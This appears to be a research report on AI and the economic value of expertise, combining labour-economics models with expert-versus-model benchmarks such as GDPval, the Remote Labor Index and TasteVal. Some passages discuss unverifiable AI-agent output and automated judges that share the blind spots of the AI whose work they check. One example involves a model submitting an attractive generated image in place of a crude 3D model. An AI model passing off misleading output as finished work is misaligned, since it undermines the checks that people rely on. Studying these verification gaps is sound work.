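Suppose the hardest task in a job has a difficulty of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. When machines can do tasks up to 0.5, workers leave those tasks to the machines and spend their time on the harder ones. They produce more, and people with expertise below 0.8 still can't compete with them, so their pay tends to rise. When machines can do tasks up to 0.8, the job no longer requires expertise. Anyone can do the remaining work, so new people enter and pay falls to the level of other unskilled work. Employment therefore tends to grow in jobs where pay falls and shrink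 in jobs where it rises.

To test this, Autor and Thompson measured how expert each task was from the wording of official job descriptions. Rare words that belong to one subject, such as "elasticity" in economics, count as signs of expertise. Rare words that turn up in many subjects, such as "pernicious", count for less. They then compared the US government's 1977 dictionary of occupations with its 2018 database, matching tasks by meaning, to see which tasks each of 303 occupations had lost and gained. Proofreaders, for instance, lost one of their least expert tasks, setting the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board, while dispatchers lost one of their most expert, rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits.

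Occupations whose remaining and new tasks required more expertise paid more and employed fewer people. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with about 18% higher wages. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with 5% lower employment over a decade, or 7% lower without controlling for broad occupational group and number of tasks. Independently of expertise, occupations with 10% more tasks had about 3% higher wages and 14% higher employment.

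The typical effect on wages is smaller than 18%, because that figure is for a change of one standard deviation, which is most of the distance between proofreaders and electricians. Few occupations changed by more than 0.3 standard deviations in a decade, and a more ordinary change of 0.1 corresponded to about a 2% change in pay. Changes in expertise explained only a small part of the differences in wage growth. The measure also misses some expertise. Senior managers, for example, score low because their job descriptions use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

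The number of accounting clerks may also have shrunk because firms need only so much bookkeeping, so faster clerks would mean fewer clerks even if plenty of people were qualified. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, but they rule it out in their model by assuming that customers buy a lot more of a service when it gets cheaper. They also could not tell how much of the wage change came from paying the same people differently and how much from different people taking the jobs.

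This model treats tacit knowledge like any other expertise. Tacit knowledge became more valuable with computerisation because conventional software automated tasks with explicit rules, which for accounting clerks were mostly the easy ones. AI that learns from examples may not automate tasks in that order. If it eventually automated every expert task, everyone in the model would do generic work for the same wage.

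### Codified knowledge and practice

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, divide expertise into two kinds instead of ranking it on a single scale. AI supplies codified knowledge, which workers mostly get from school. Practice-based knowledge, such as a surgeon's sense that the tension in a piece of tissue is wrong, comes from experience and stays with the worker. The two combine to produce output F:

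F = [αZ^ρ + (1 − α)T^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Z is codified knowledge, the worker's own plus the machine's, and T is practice-based knowledge. α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on codified knowledge, and ρ sets how well one kind can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and the further ρ falls below zero, the more output depends on whichever kind is scarcer. Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume ρ is negative.

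With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the formula simplifies to F = 2ZT/(Z + T). Suppose a worker has one unit of each kind of knowledge, and each unit earns what one more unit would add to output. Output is 1, and each unit earns 0.50. If an AI system adds one unit of codified knowledge, raising Z to 2, output rises to 1.33. The worker's codified unit then earns 0.22, because the machine's unit does the same job. The tacit unit earns 0.89, because it is combined with twice as much codified knowledge and nothing else can take its place.

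The pay of codified knowledge falls whether or not ρ is negative, but part of the result for tacit knowledge depends on a negative ρ. At ρ = 0.5, where the two kinds replace each other fairly easily, the tacit unit's pay would still rise, but only from 0.50 to 0.60, while output would rise to 1.46, so its share of output would fall from 50% to 41%. That share determines the percentage that a year of experience adds to pay, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues need a negative ρ to predict that experience will become more valuable. They assume a negative ρ and do not estimate it.

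They also allow for some experience becoming outdated. People learn fastest early in their careers, so the rising value of practice helps them most then. Routines tied to old tools build up over a career and lose value when the tools change. An extra year of experience should therefore become worth more to a junior worker and less to a senior one, and they find this pattern in US wages since the release of ChatGPT.

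### If machines also have practice-based knowledge

Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume that machines add nothing to T, but the customer-support assistant that spread the best workers' habits to newcomers is evidence against this. Dropping the assumption is this report's own extension of their model, and the result is easy to calculate with the same formula.

Let T, like Z, be the sum of what the worker and the machine supply. The worker has one unit of each kind throughout.

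| What the machine adds | Z | T | Output | Pay of the worker's codified unit | Pay of the worker's tacit unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 codified unit | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 1 codified and 9 tacit units | 2 | 10 | 3.33 | 1.39 | 0.06 |
| 9 units of each | 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding nine machine units of tacit knowledge raises output from 1.33 to 3.33 but cuts the pay for the worker's one unit from 0.89 to 0.06. The worker's knowledge is unchanged and still useful, but there is now ten times as much tacit knowledge in total. In this formula, people who disagree about whether AI makes tacit knowledge more or less valuable are disagreeing about whether machines add to that total, T.

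The size of the loss depends on what else machines supply. In the third row, codified knowledge is the scarce kind, and the worker's unit of it earns more than ever. That is unlikely, since codified knowledge is the easiest kind for machines to acquire. In the last row, machines supply plenty of both kinds and each of the worker's units earns 0.50 again, but the worker's total pay is a tenth of the output instead of all of it.

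These are also only quantities. The formula does not give the price of another unit of T from a machine, and if that price is below 0.50, a buyer has no reason to pay a person 0.50.

### Cheap work and costly checking

Even if machines acquire much practice-based knowledge, somebody may still have to check their work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) centre their theory on this in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In economic models, artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any valuable work given enough computing power.

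They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result, meaning checking that it is correct and fit for its purpose. The cost of automating falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying falls slowly, they argue, because it depends on people's time and experience. This explains why chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code spread first: a user can check what they produce in seconds. Comparing the two costs gives four zones of work:

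| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the safe industrial zone, machines do the work and people can afford to check it. Pay for doing the work falls towards the cost of the computing power, however much training the work used to require. In the runaway risk zone, machines can do the work but nobody can afford to check it. This could include a long project by an AI agent, with faults that might take years to appear. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use the unchecked output anyway, because each firm keeps the gains and other people bear much of the risk.

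People keep their work in the human artisan zone because machines can't do it and customers can tell whether it is good. Experts in the pure tacit zone may not be paid much, even though it looks like the safest place for them, because buyers who can't afford to check the results have trouble telling a real expert from a confident impostor.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that value will move from doing work to verifying it. The winners would be people who can tell good output from bad, owners of reliable data to check against, and firms willing to pay if the output turns out to be wrong. They think experts' tacit knowledge will matter most for checking, at least until experts help train their own replacements, a problem they call the "codifier's curse".

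The weak point is the assumption that humans must do the checking. Mathematics is a counterexample, because a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language in which a computer program checks every step against fixed logical rules. The check takes little effort however long the proof is, and no mathematician has to follow the argument. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, but the statement may take up a page when the proof takes up thousands. Proving and verifying both take far less work than they did, and the skill of finding mistakes in other people's proofs is worth less.

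Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI produces false confidence when both systems make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and a second system checks its work. A checker that catches 80 of the errors leaves 20, but one that shares most of the first system's blind spots and catches only 20 leaves 80, and the firm may still believe that all the work has been properly checked. A proof checker avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from examples and so can't pick up the blind spots of the system that wrote the proof.

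The value of a human checker depends on how many errors remain. Suppose that in a batch of 1,000 cases each error costs $1,000, and an expert who reviews every case would catch half of them. With 80 errors remaining, the review saves $40,000, or $40 per case. With 20 remaining, it saves $10 per case. If a better AI checker left only one error, the review would save 50 cents per case, and few experts would work for that. Better AI can therefore reduce the value of verification, as it did the value of the original work.

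Whether this happens will vary by trade. Developers can build and test a good automatic checker where the right answer is soon known, as when a program crashes or a patient's biopsy comes back. They will have more trouble where the standard is what a community will accept, or where the results of a decision take decades to appear. Catalini and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that human intuition is largely a way of processing data that nobody has yet learnt to compress, in which case machines could acquire it too. Some of the value they assign to verification is also not a return on knowledge, since an insurer can promise to pay for errors without knowing how to find them, as long as it knows how often they happen.

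### Comparative advantage and the price of computing power

Even if machines were better than people at everything, including checking work, people could still have jobs because of comparative advantage. It is efficient to give a job to whoever gives up the least other output by doing it, even if someone else would do it better.

Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce either medical research worth $1,000 a day or 20 accident reports a day. A person can write four reports a day and can't do the research. The machine is better at both, but having the person write four reports frees a fifth of the machine's day for research worth $200. A company therefore gains by hiring the person for anything less than $200 a day.

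The $200 is also the most the person can earn. If they asked for more, the company would do better to move computing power from research to writing the reports. The limit changes with the technology. If better software lets the machine write 200 reports a day, four reports take a fiftieth of its day, and the limit falls to $20. If the machine's research becomes worth $5,000 a day and it writes reports no faster, the limit rises to $1,000. Comparative advantage means there is always something worth paying a person to do, but the pay may not be enough to live on.

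Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out this logic for a whole economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. In a set of lecture slides, Restrepo writes the total amount of each kind of work as

X = L + Q/α

Here L is the work that people do, Q is the computing power that companies devote to the same kind of work, and α (unrelated to the α of Levy Yeyati and colleagues) is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. A person who does one unit of work frees α units of computing power, so nobody will pay more for that work than those α units are worth elsewhere.

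Expert skills used to earn a premium because they were necessary and few people had them. Under Restrepo's limit, scarcity no longer keeps their price high. The maximum pay for a skill that takes 20 years to learn is the same as for one that takes a week if the same amount of computing power can replace them. Tacit knowledge would keep a high price only where a machine needs a lot of computation to match it.

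Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, and supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work. It may permanently leave some supplementary work to people, including experts, because growth doesn't depend on that work and computing power is more valuable elsewhere. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), Restrepo suggests that much of today's work may be supplementary and may never be automated.

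In the long run, wages in this model approach the value of the computing power that could reproduce the work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. The share can shrink even if pay doesn't fall. If a person earns $200 a day while output per person grows from $400 to $40,000 a day, labour's share falls from 50% to 0.5%. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, similarly finds that models in which capital becomes a better substitute for labour typically predict faster growth and a smaller share for workers.

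Restrepo's long-run conclusion assumes that computing power can eventually take over all essential work at a manageable cost, which could take a long time for physical work. People easily see, move and handle objects, but these tasks can take a machine an enormous amount of computation, while mathematics can take relatively little. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds it to the model by giving physical tasks a higher α. If essential physical tasks need far more computing power than is available, people keep doing them and labour keeps a positive share of income, even while the economy grows. That share lasts indefinitely only if machines can never do the tasks or the supply of computing power stops growing.

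On this account, a plumber's feel for a corroded joint could keep its value longer than a lawyer's judgement of a contract, though better robots would lower α and with it the ceiling on the plumber's pay. The same limit would apply to pay for research. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, point out that Restrepo extends the model to the automation of science, which may matter especially for growth. Where computers can make the same discoveries, a scientist's tacit knowledge would be worth no more than the computation it saved.

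None of this applies to work that buyers want specifically from a person, such as a live concert or a visit from a friendly nurse. The ceiling also depends on the machine's work being as good as the person's in real conditions, which Restrepo assumes and does not try to show.

### Who trains the next experts

The preceding models take today's experts as given, but most experts learnt their trade by doing simple work for someone more skilled. Junior bankers, lawyers and doctors accept long hours or low pay partly in return for watching good practitioners at work. If machines do the simple work, experts have less reason to hire juniors.

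*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how automating routine work affects the passing of skills from experts to novices. In the model, people spend the first half of their working lives as novices and the second half as experts. Novices do routine tasks for several experts and learn from the best one they meet, unless they have a better idea of their own. When machines do the routine tasks, each novice works with fewer experts. Output rises at first, but the next generation of experts is less skilled than it would have been.

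In the October 2025 version of the paper, Ide estimated the loss in annual growth, in percentage points, with the formula

loss = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/n)]

Ide sets the normal growth rate g at 2%, the share x of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge at 65%, the spread θ of skill among experts at 0.5, and the number of years n in each half of a career at 20. The remaining term, a, is the fraction of entry-level tasks that AI takes over. If AI takes over 30% of these tasks, a·x^(1/θ) is 0.3 × 0.65², or 0.127. Subtracting this from 1 leaves 0.873, and raising that to the power of 0.025 gives 0.9966, which lowers annual growth by about 0.35 percentage points. If AI takes over 5% of the tasks, annual growth falls by about 0.05 points.

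In the 30% case, Ide combined the slower growth with a separate forecast that AI will raise productivity by a one-time 7%. The slower growth cancels that gain within 20 years, and by 2100 output per person is 14% lower than it would have been without AI. In the 5% case, a gain of 0.71% disappears within 15 years, and output ends up 2.7% lower.

Ide calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations, and they deserve no more weight than that. They rely heavily on the 65% figure, which comes from research on how knowledge spreads in general, not from measurements of apprenticeship. They also assume that AI only replaces novices, and leave out any help it might give with new ideas or teaching. The main text of a 2026 revision no longer includes an estimate of the growth cost.

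The revision also changes the mechanism. Every novice still finds a job, but some get a less skilled mentor. Each working expert needs a fixed number of novices, and each novice acquires the skill of the expert they work for. When machines take over some of the tasks, the best experts hire fewer novices. The remaining novices work for less skilled experts, who would otherwise not have had enough help to work. Output rises immediately because more experts are working and machines are more productive than the novices they replace, but the best methods spread to fewer people.

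In the revised model, output grows by a factor of (novices per expert)^θ each period, or half a career. In one of Ide's examples, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, experts hire 1.7 novices each before the machines improve and 1.2 afterwards. With θ at 0.5, growth falls from about 30% per period to about 10%. When the machines improve, output is immediately 68% higher than it would otherwise have been, but the lead shrinks every period and is gone by the third.

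Ide argues that novices can't pay the best experts enough to keep taking them on instead of using machines. Novices have little money, and no bank will lend against tacit knowledge, because it can't inspect or repossess it. They can only compensate experts by accepting low wages, and wages can't fall below zero. The best experts therefore never receive the full value of the training they provide, so when they replace a novice with a machine, they ignore part of the value of what the novice would have learnt. If people care enough about the future, the economy can end up worse off.

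Some evidence from outside AI suggests that early mentors and workplaces matter this much. Ide cites a study of economists who finished their training when universities were doing little hiring. They got first jobs at lower-ranked institutions and were still less productive researchers years later. In another study, young software engineers received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code.

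Automation can also have the opposite effect. If machines save experts time, each expert can run more projects, and the best experts might hire more novices than before. Ide shows that this is possible when machines are much more productive than novices and the remaining novices don't take up most of the expert's attention. AI could also teach. In the 2025 version, an assistant that gives expert-level advice makes up for some of the lost training, but it also gives novices less reason to train.

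Catalini and colleagues call the loss of entry-level work the "missing junior loop", and they worry most that it will leave too few people able to check the machines' work. People learn to recognise bad work by doing a lot of routine work themselves, and automating that work now would take away the practice. Catalini and colleagues also expect simulated practice with AI to shorten the time it takes to become an expert, which would help offset the shortage.

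All of these harms depend on human tacit knowledge remaining necessary. In Ide's model, nothing can be produced without a human expert, however good the machines become. If machines supplied the experts' judgement as well, a generation that never acquired it would have lost something, but output would not necessarily fall. Ide considers this possibility and thinks much of today's tacit knowledge would stay valuable, because people would still need it to judge when AI output is reliable. Catalini and colleagues make the same assumption about human verification.

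If replacing novices with AI turns out to be a mistake, it is hard to reverse, because training a new generation of experts takes about as long as training the last one did. Ide also calculated what would happen if AI displaced novices for only 20 years before firms created new junior jobs. Growth returned to its old rate, but the economy permanently had less tacit knowledge, and that loss wiped out the one-time gain from AI.

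## Tests that set experts against models

Forecasts that AI will make expertise cheap assume that machines can do experts' work as well as the experts. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this assumption by giving people and AI systems the same assignment. The scores vary widely from test to test, even for a single model.

### Office documents and freelance projects

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well models do paid professional work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP (Arora, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, drawing on their own jobs. Each task has a written request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a spreadsheet. The model receives the request and files and makes its own version of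 the product. Another professional from the same occupation compares the two versions without knowing which one the model made, and either prefers one or rates them equally good.

When OpenAI launched the test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of these comparisons. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9%, and the top model reached about 74% in an updated set of results. Counting ties in the model's favour makes sense for questions about pay, because a buyer who finds two documents equally good has no reason to pay more for the human one.

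Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, rates newer models using a test adapted from GDPval. It uses the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. A gap of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a 2026 newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, lists Claude Opus 5 at 1861, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. In September, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was ahead on several other tests. Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have put less work into each document. A ranking of models does not show how often any of them beats a professional. The 74% is a better guide to that, and the newest models would probably do better.

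The Remote Labor Index, which Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety built, gives very different results. It uses whole projects that freelancers had already completed on Upwork, including 3D models, architectural plans, videos, audio and web applications. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average and cost an average of $632.60, though half cost $200 or less. For each project, three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

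GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval but had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Stronger models have come out since then. Some of the rise came from a bigger budget and a second agent. The first agents could spend $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had another agent criticising its drafts.

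The gap between the two tests is more likely due to the kind of product than to project length. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. In minutes, they finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time video game, which a skilled person does quickly. Models can make many office documents by writing text or code, but a floor plan or an animation requires them to operate professional software and look closely at the result. When the index launched, evaluators found amateurish quality in 45.6% of failures and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%.

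One project asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a new marquise-cut stone, which is long and pointed at both ends. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety judged the rounded prongs, the claws that hold the stone, to be unprofessional. Jewellers usually put V-shaped prongs around the points of a marquise stone because the points chip easily, and those may be what the ring lacked. If so, tacit knowledge was not the obstacle, because the model failed to apply a practice that jewellery guides explain.

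The index also provides some evidence on whether AI can check AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that inspected the project files, and adjusted its strictness until it agreed overall with people on older models. On GPT-5.5's work, the judge accepted 17.9% of projects and people accepted 6.3%, so people rejected at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see this, but the judge was unreliable at operating the software, just as the AI workers were. Catalini and colleagues warned of this shared blind spot, and as long as it lasts, people who can inspect such files have a skill they can sell.

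### Diagnosing simulated patients

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests before naming a disease. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

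This format is more demanding than a written examination, which gives all the relevant facts at once. In a version Microsoft described in 2025, a language model had the case file and revealed a finding only when the doctor or the system asked for it. Polanyi's medical student, who had only studied the textbook, would do badly on this test. MAI-DxO did well, so the skill of choosing the next question is not unique to practising doctors.

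Choosing a question is still easier than examining a patient, because the answers came from case files in which a clinician had already felt the abdomen or noticed the faint rash and judged it worth recording. The journal's cases are also puzzles that a generalist would normally send to a specialist, so 36% is a better score than it looks. The emergency cases are a fairer test of generalists, and the gap there was still 33 percentage points.

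The study gives strong evidence that the typical generalist adds little that the system lacks when diagnosing from recorded findings. Other trials test whether physicians do better when using such a system.

### Designing experiments

Research taste is harder to test than diagnosis because nobody has a list of right answers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by testing only the experimental part of taste, which is how well someone who is given a problem chooses experiments and learns from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight problems of the kind that AI developers work on, such as selecting training data, and kept them secret so that no solutions could leak into the models' training.

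An example they published, from a task they did not use, shows what the work involves. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of uncleaned web text in nine languages, and must select 500 million to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts good text in each language, and all nine count equally. But the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has to decide how strictly to filter out spam, how much space to give each language and how often to repeat the scarce Zulu pages. These questions have no textbook answers, and each experiment uses up part of a fixed budget.

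To separate judgement from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 write all the code for the experiments. The researcher, whether a person or a model, describes an experiment in words, and Opus 4.8 codes it, runs it and reports the results. It is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip for AI work, and must finish within 120 hours.

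Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. This is a high bar for the models, whose scores are averages of up to six attempts per task.

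The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the expert needed to reach a certain score divided by the time the model needed. Because the two rarely finish with the same score, the comparison uses the lower final score. If the expert finishes with a score of 70 after 40 hours and the model passes 70 after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes with 50 after 40 hours, and the expert had reached 50 after 4 hours, the multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1.

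Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), as if it had matched the best expert's final result in about 17 hours instead of 40. The interval is wide because results differ greatly from task to task and there are few tasks, only seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one. Even the low end is above the best expert's multiplier of 1.

### Why the multiplier accelerated and the scores did not

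The multiplier doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every 3 months since. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores regardless of computing time, setting a crude solution at 0 and the best expert's at 1. This measure has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

Diminishing returns probably explain much of the difference. Early experiments tend to bring larger gains than later ones, so an expert may get most of the way in a few hours and spend the rest of the budget on the remaining gap. A model that closes that gap catches up with many hours of the expert's work. In the invented example below, each new model's final score is about 20% higher than the previous model's.

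| Model | Final score (best expert = 1) | Hours the expert took to reach that score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 4 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.69 | 7 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.83 | 14 | 0.35 |
| D | 1.00 | 40 | 1.00 |

The final scores improve at a steady rate, but the multiplier rises by 75%, then doubles, then nearly triples. Once a model surpasses the expert, its multiplier depends on how early it reaches the expert's final score, so a model that works faster can get a higher multiplier without a higher final score. To keep the measure informative above the expert's level, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the results back into human terms.

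The acceleration is therefore real, but it is in how much computing time good choices save. That directly helps a laboratory that is short of chips, but one that wants the best result it can get in a fixed time would be more interested in the final scores, which have improved more slowly.

The records of the attempts also show that the experts did some things better. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied by chance between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts typically changed one thing at a time. People often learn both habits through apprenticeship, but a supervisor could also put them into a sentence of instructions.

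Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, and none had a component that was missing from the published literature. The experts did not invent anything either. About 72% of their submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a known method. On these tasks, at least, the experts' advantage over earlier models came from choosing and combining known techniques well, a skill that Opus 5.5 has now matched.

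### Proposing and judging ideas

TasteVal supplies the problem, so it does not test the skill of finding one worth solving. To test that skill, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had AI agents search a collection of literature up to the end of 2025 from four areas of computer science and write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that the same communities published between January and August 2026.

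Zhong and colleagues compared which earlier papers each document cited. They also had one language model summarise each document under five headings (type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan) and another check which headings matched. Rare matches counted for more than common ones. To set a human level, they compared the 2026 papers with one another in the same way.

The AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. Their problems and motivations often matched those of researchers, but their concrete approaches and plans seldom did. Giving the agents a map of the field barely helped, and using up to 17 times as many agents left the score well below the human level.

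The 18% figure is not a reliable measure of how good the ideas were. The human level is itself low, since the 2026 papers matched one another on ideas by only 10.5% to 13.9%, depending on the area. The people who wrote them could also read papers that came out during 2026, while the agents' library stopped at the end of 2025. Some of the models were also small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

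The ranking of the models is also odd. Models that finished training before 2026 matched more human ideas than later ones. In machine learning systems, when agents could read one another's earlier proposals, Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched 6.0% of the ideas, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released 15 months later, matched 2.3%. Newer models are better at most research tasks, so this is hard to explain if matching is a good measure of judgement.

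An AI proposal with no human counterpart might be a good idea that people had missed, so Zhong and colleagues had experts review AI proposals and 2026 papers without knowing which was which. The experts rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chances of success, and gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper. This is the best evidence in the study that the agents' ideas were worse, not just different. The comparison did favor the human papers, because people mostly publish ideas that worked, and the AI's ideas had not been filtered that way.

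Judging ideas is a separate skill from having them, and a valuable one if machines can write thousands of proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the AI safety proposals that experienced researchers prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question.

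At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, a researcher from the other discussion pair agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Each researcher then talked through the differences with their partner and revised the scores. Among revised scores that researchers were strongly confident in, agreement with the other pair rose to 68%.

Recordings of the discussions show why the experts had disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal after having about six minutes to read and score it. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More careful reading would prevent the misreadings, but the other disagreements came from differences in judgement that experience had not settled.

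For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Researchers agreed with each other on these pairs about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and most other models did no better than chance. Fable 5 gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question, which the researchers had been told to disregard. Its agreement was 69% on pairs that answered different questions, where this mattered less.

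The human figure is inflated because the selection kept the pairs on which people were most likely to agree. The researchers also discussed their choices before settling on them, and the models did not. With 92 pairs, each model's score could easily be 10 points too high or too low. There is probably a gap between Fable 5 and two researchers who have discussed a proposal, but its size is uncertain.

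### Agreement and quality

TASTE and the matching scores in IdeaTaste measure agreement with people, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. Agreement is a reasonable stand-in for quality if the people are usually right, but it can still mislead.

Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and that researchers make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability p, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

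agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If the researchers make mistakes independently, their 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would therefore score only about 87%. Fable 5's score of 60% would mean that it was right about 64% of the time, because some of its apparent mistakes would be the researchers'. If the researchers tend to make the same mistakes, which is plausible for ten people from two neighbouring programmes, they are right less often than their agreement suggests. A model could then score higher by making the same mistakes than by avoiding them.

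Goldberg's simple formula, which beat all his clinicians, would also have lost points on a test of agreement with them. Goldberg could show that the formula was better because he had the patients' diagnoses. In TasteVal, a computer's score for each result serves the same purpose, and the best model beat the experts.

The two kinds of test may therefore disagree because models have learnt easily scored work faster than work that depends on opinion, or because opinion is a poor measure. The blinded reviews in IdeaTaste support the first explanation, since experts expected the AI's ideas to fail more often. The initial 53% agreement supports the second. If experienced researchers choose between proposals almost at random when they work alone and quickly, their unaided judgement of a written proposal is worth little, whether or not a machine can imitate it, though their discussions seem to be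 worth more. A study that funded a random sample of the proposals and recorded the results could show which explanation is right, but it would be slow and expensive.

### What the written brief supplies

All these tests begin with a document. In GDPval, the person who wrote the request had already decided what the client needed, which files mattered and what form the answer should take. Much of this is relational tacit knowledge, which an expert normally gathers from colleagues, past jobs and the client's reactions. Writing the brief makes it explicit and gives it to the model. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, made a similar point about GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They expect progress on both to correlate with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do a whole job.

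Experts and models both get a brief, so the comparison is fair in a narrow sense. But this puts an employee who has worked with the same client for ten years in the same position as a stranger. The Remote Labor Index goes further by leaving out projects that need direct contact with clients, such as customer service and tutoring, and projects whose results take a long time to judge. It draws on 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Written tests of laboratory skill have a similar weakness.

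Models performed worse in two experiments that gave them less information about the task. When OpenAI shortened GDPval requests by leaving out some of the context, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what was missing. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the explanation of the scoring from four TasteVal tasks and gave the researcher no scores along the way. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, the drops were not statistically significant. The experts never tried the harder versions and would presumably have slowed down too, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how Opus 5.0 would compare with them.

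Without the scores, Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden test data looked like, found similar public data and built its own test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and the results often predicted the real scores poorly. Experienced researchers decide how to measure progress without being told, and Opus 5.0 had begun to do the same.

Quick feedback also makes the tests easier than most research. Scoring a TasteVal submission typically takes less than 10 minutes and gives nearly the same score each time, and all the work fits on one chip. In ordinary research, results may take months and still be ambiguous, so tacit judgement about which early signs to trust might matter more. Jaffe and Sherburn list the quick feedback among the reasons their results may overstate what models can do in a leading AI laboratory.

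Tests closer to a real workplace support the caution. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate the organisation. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could not yet do so.

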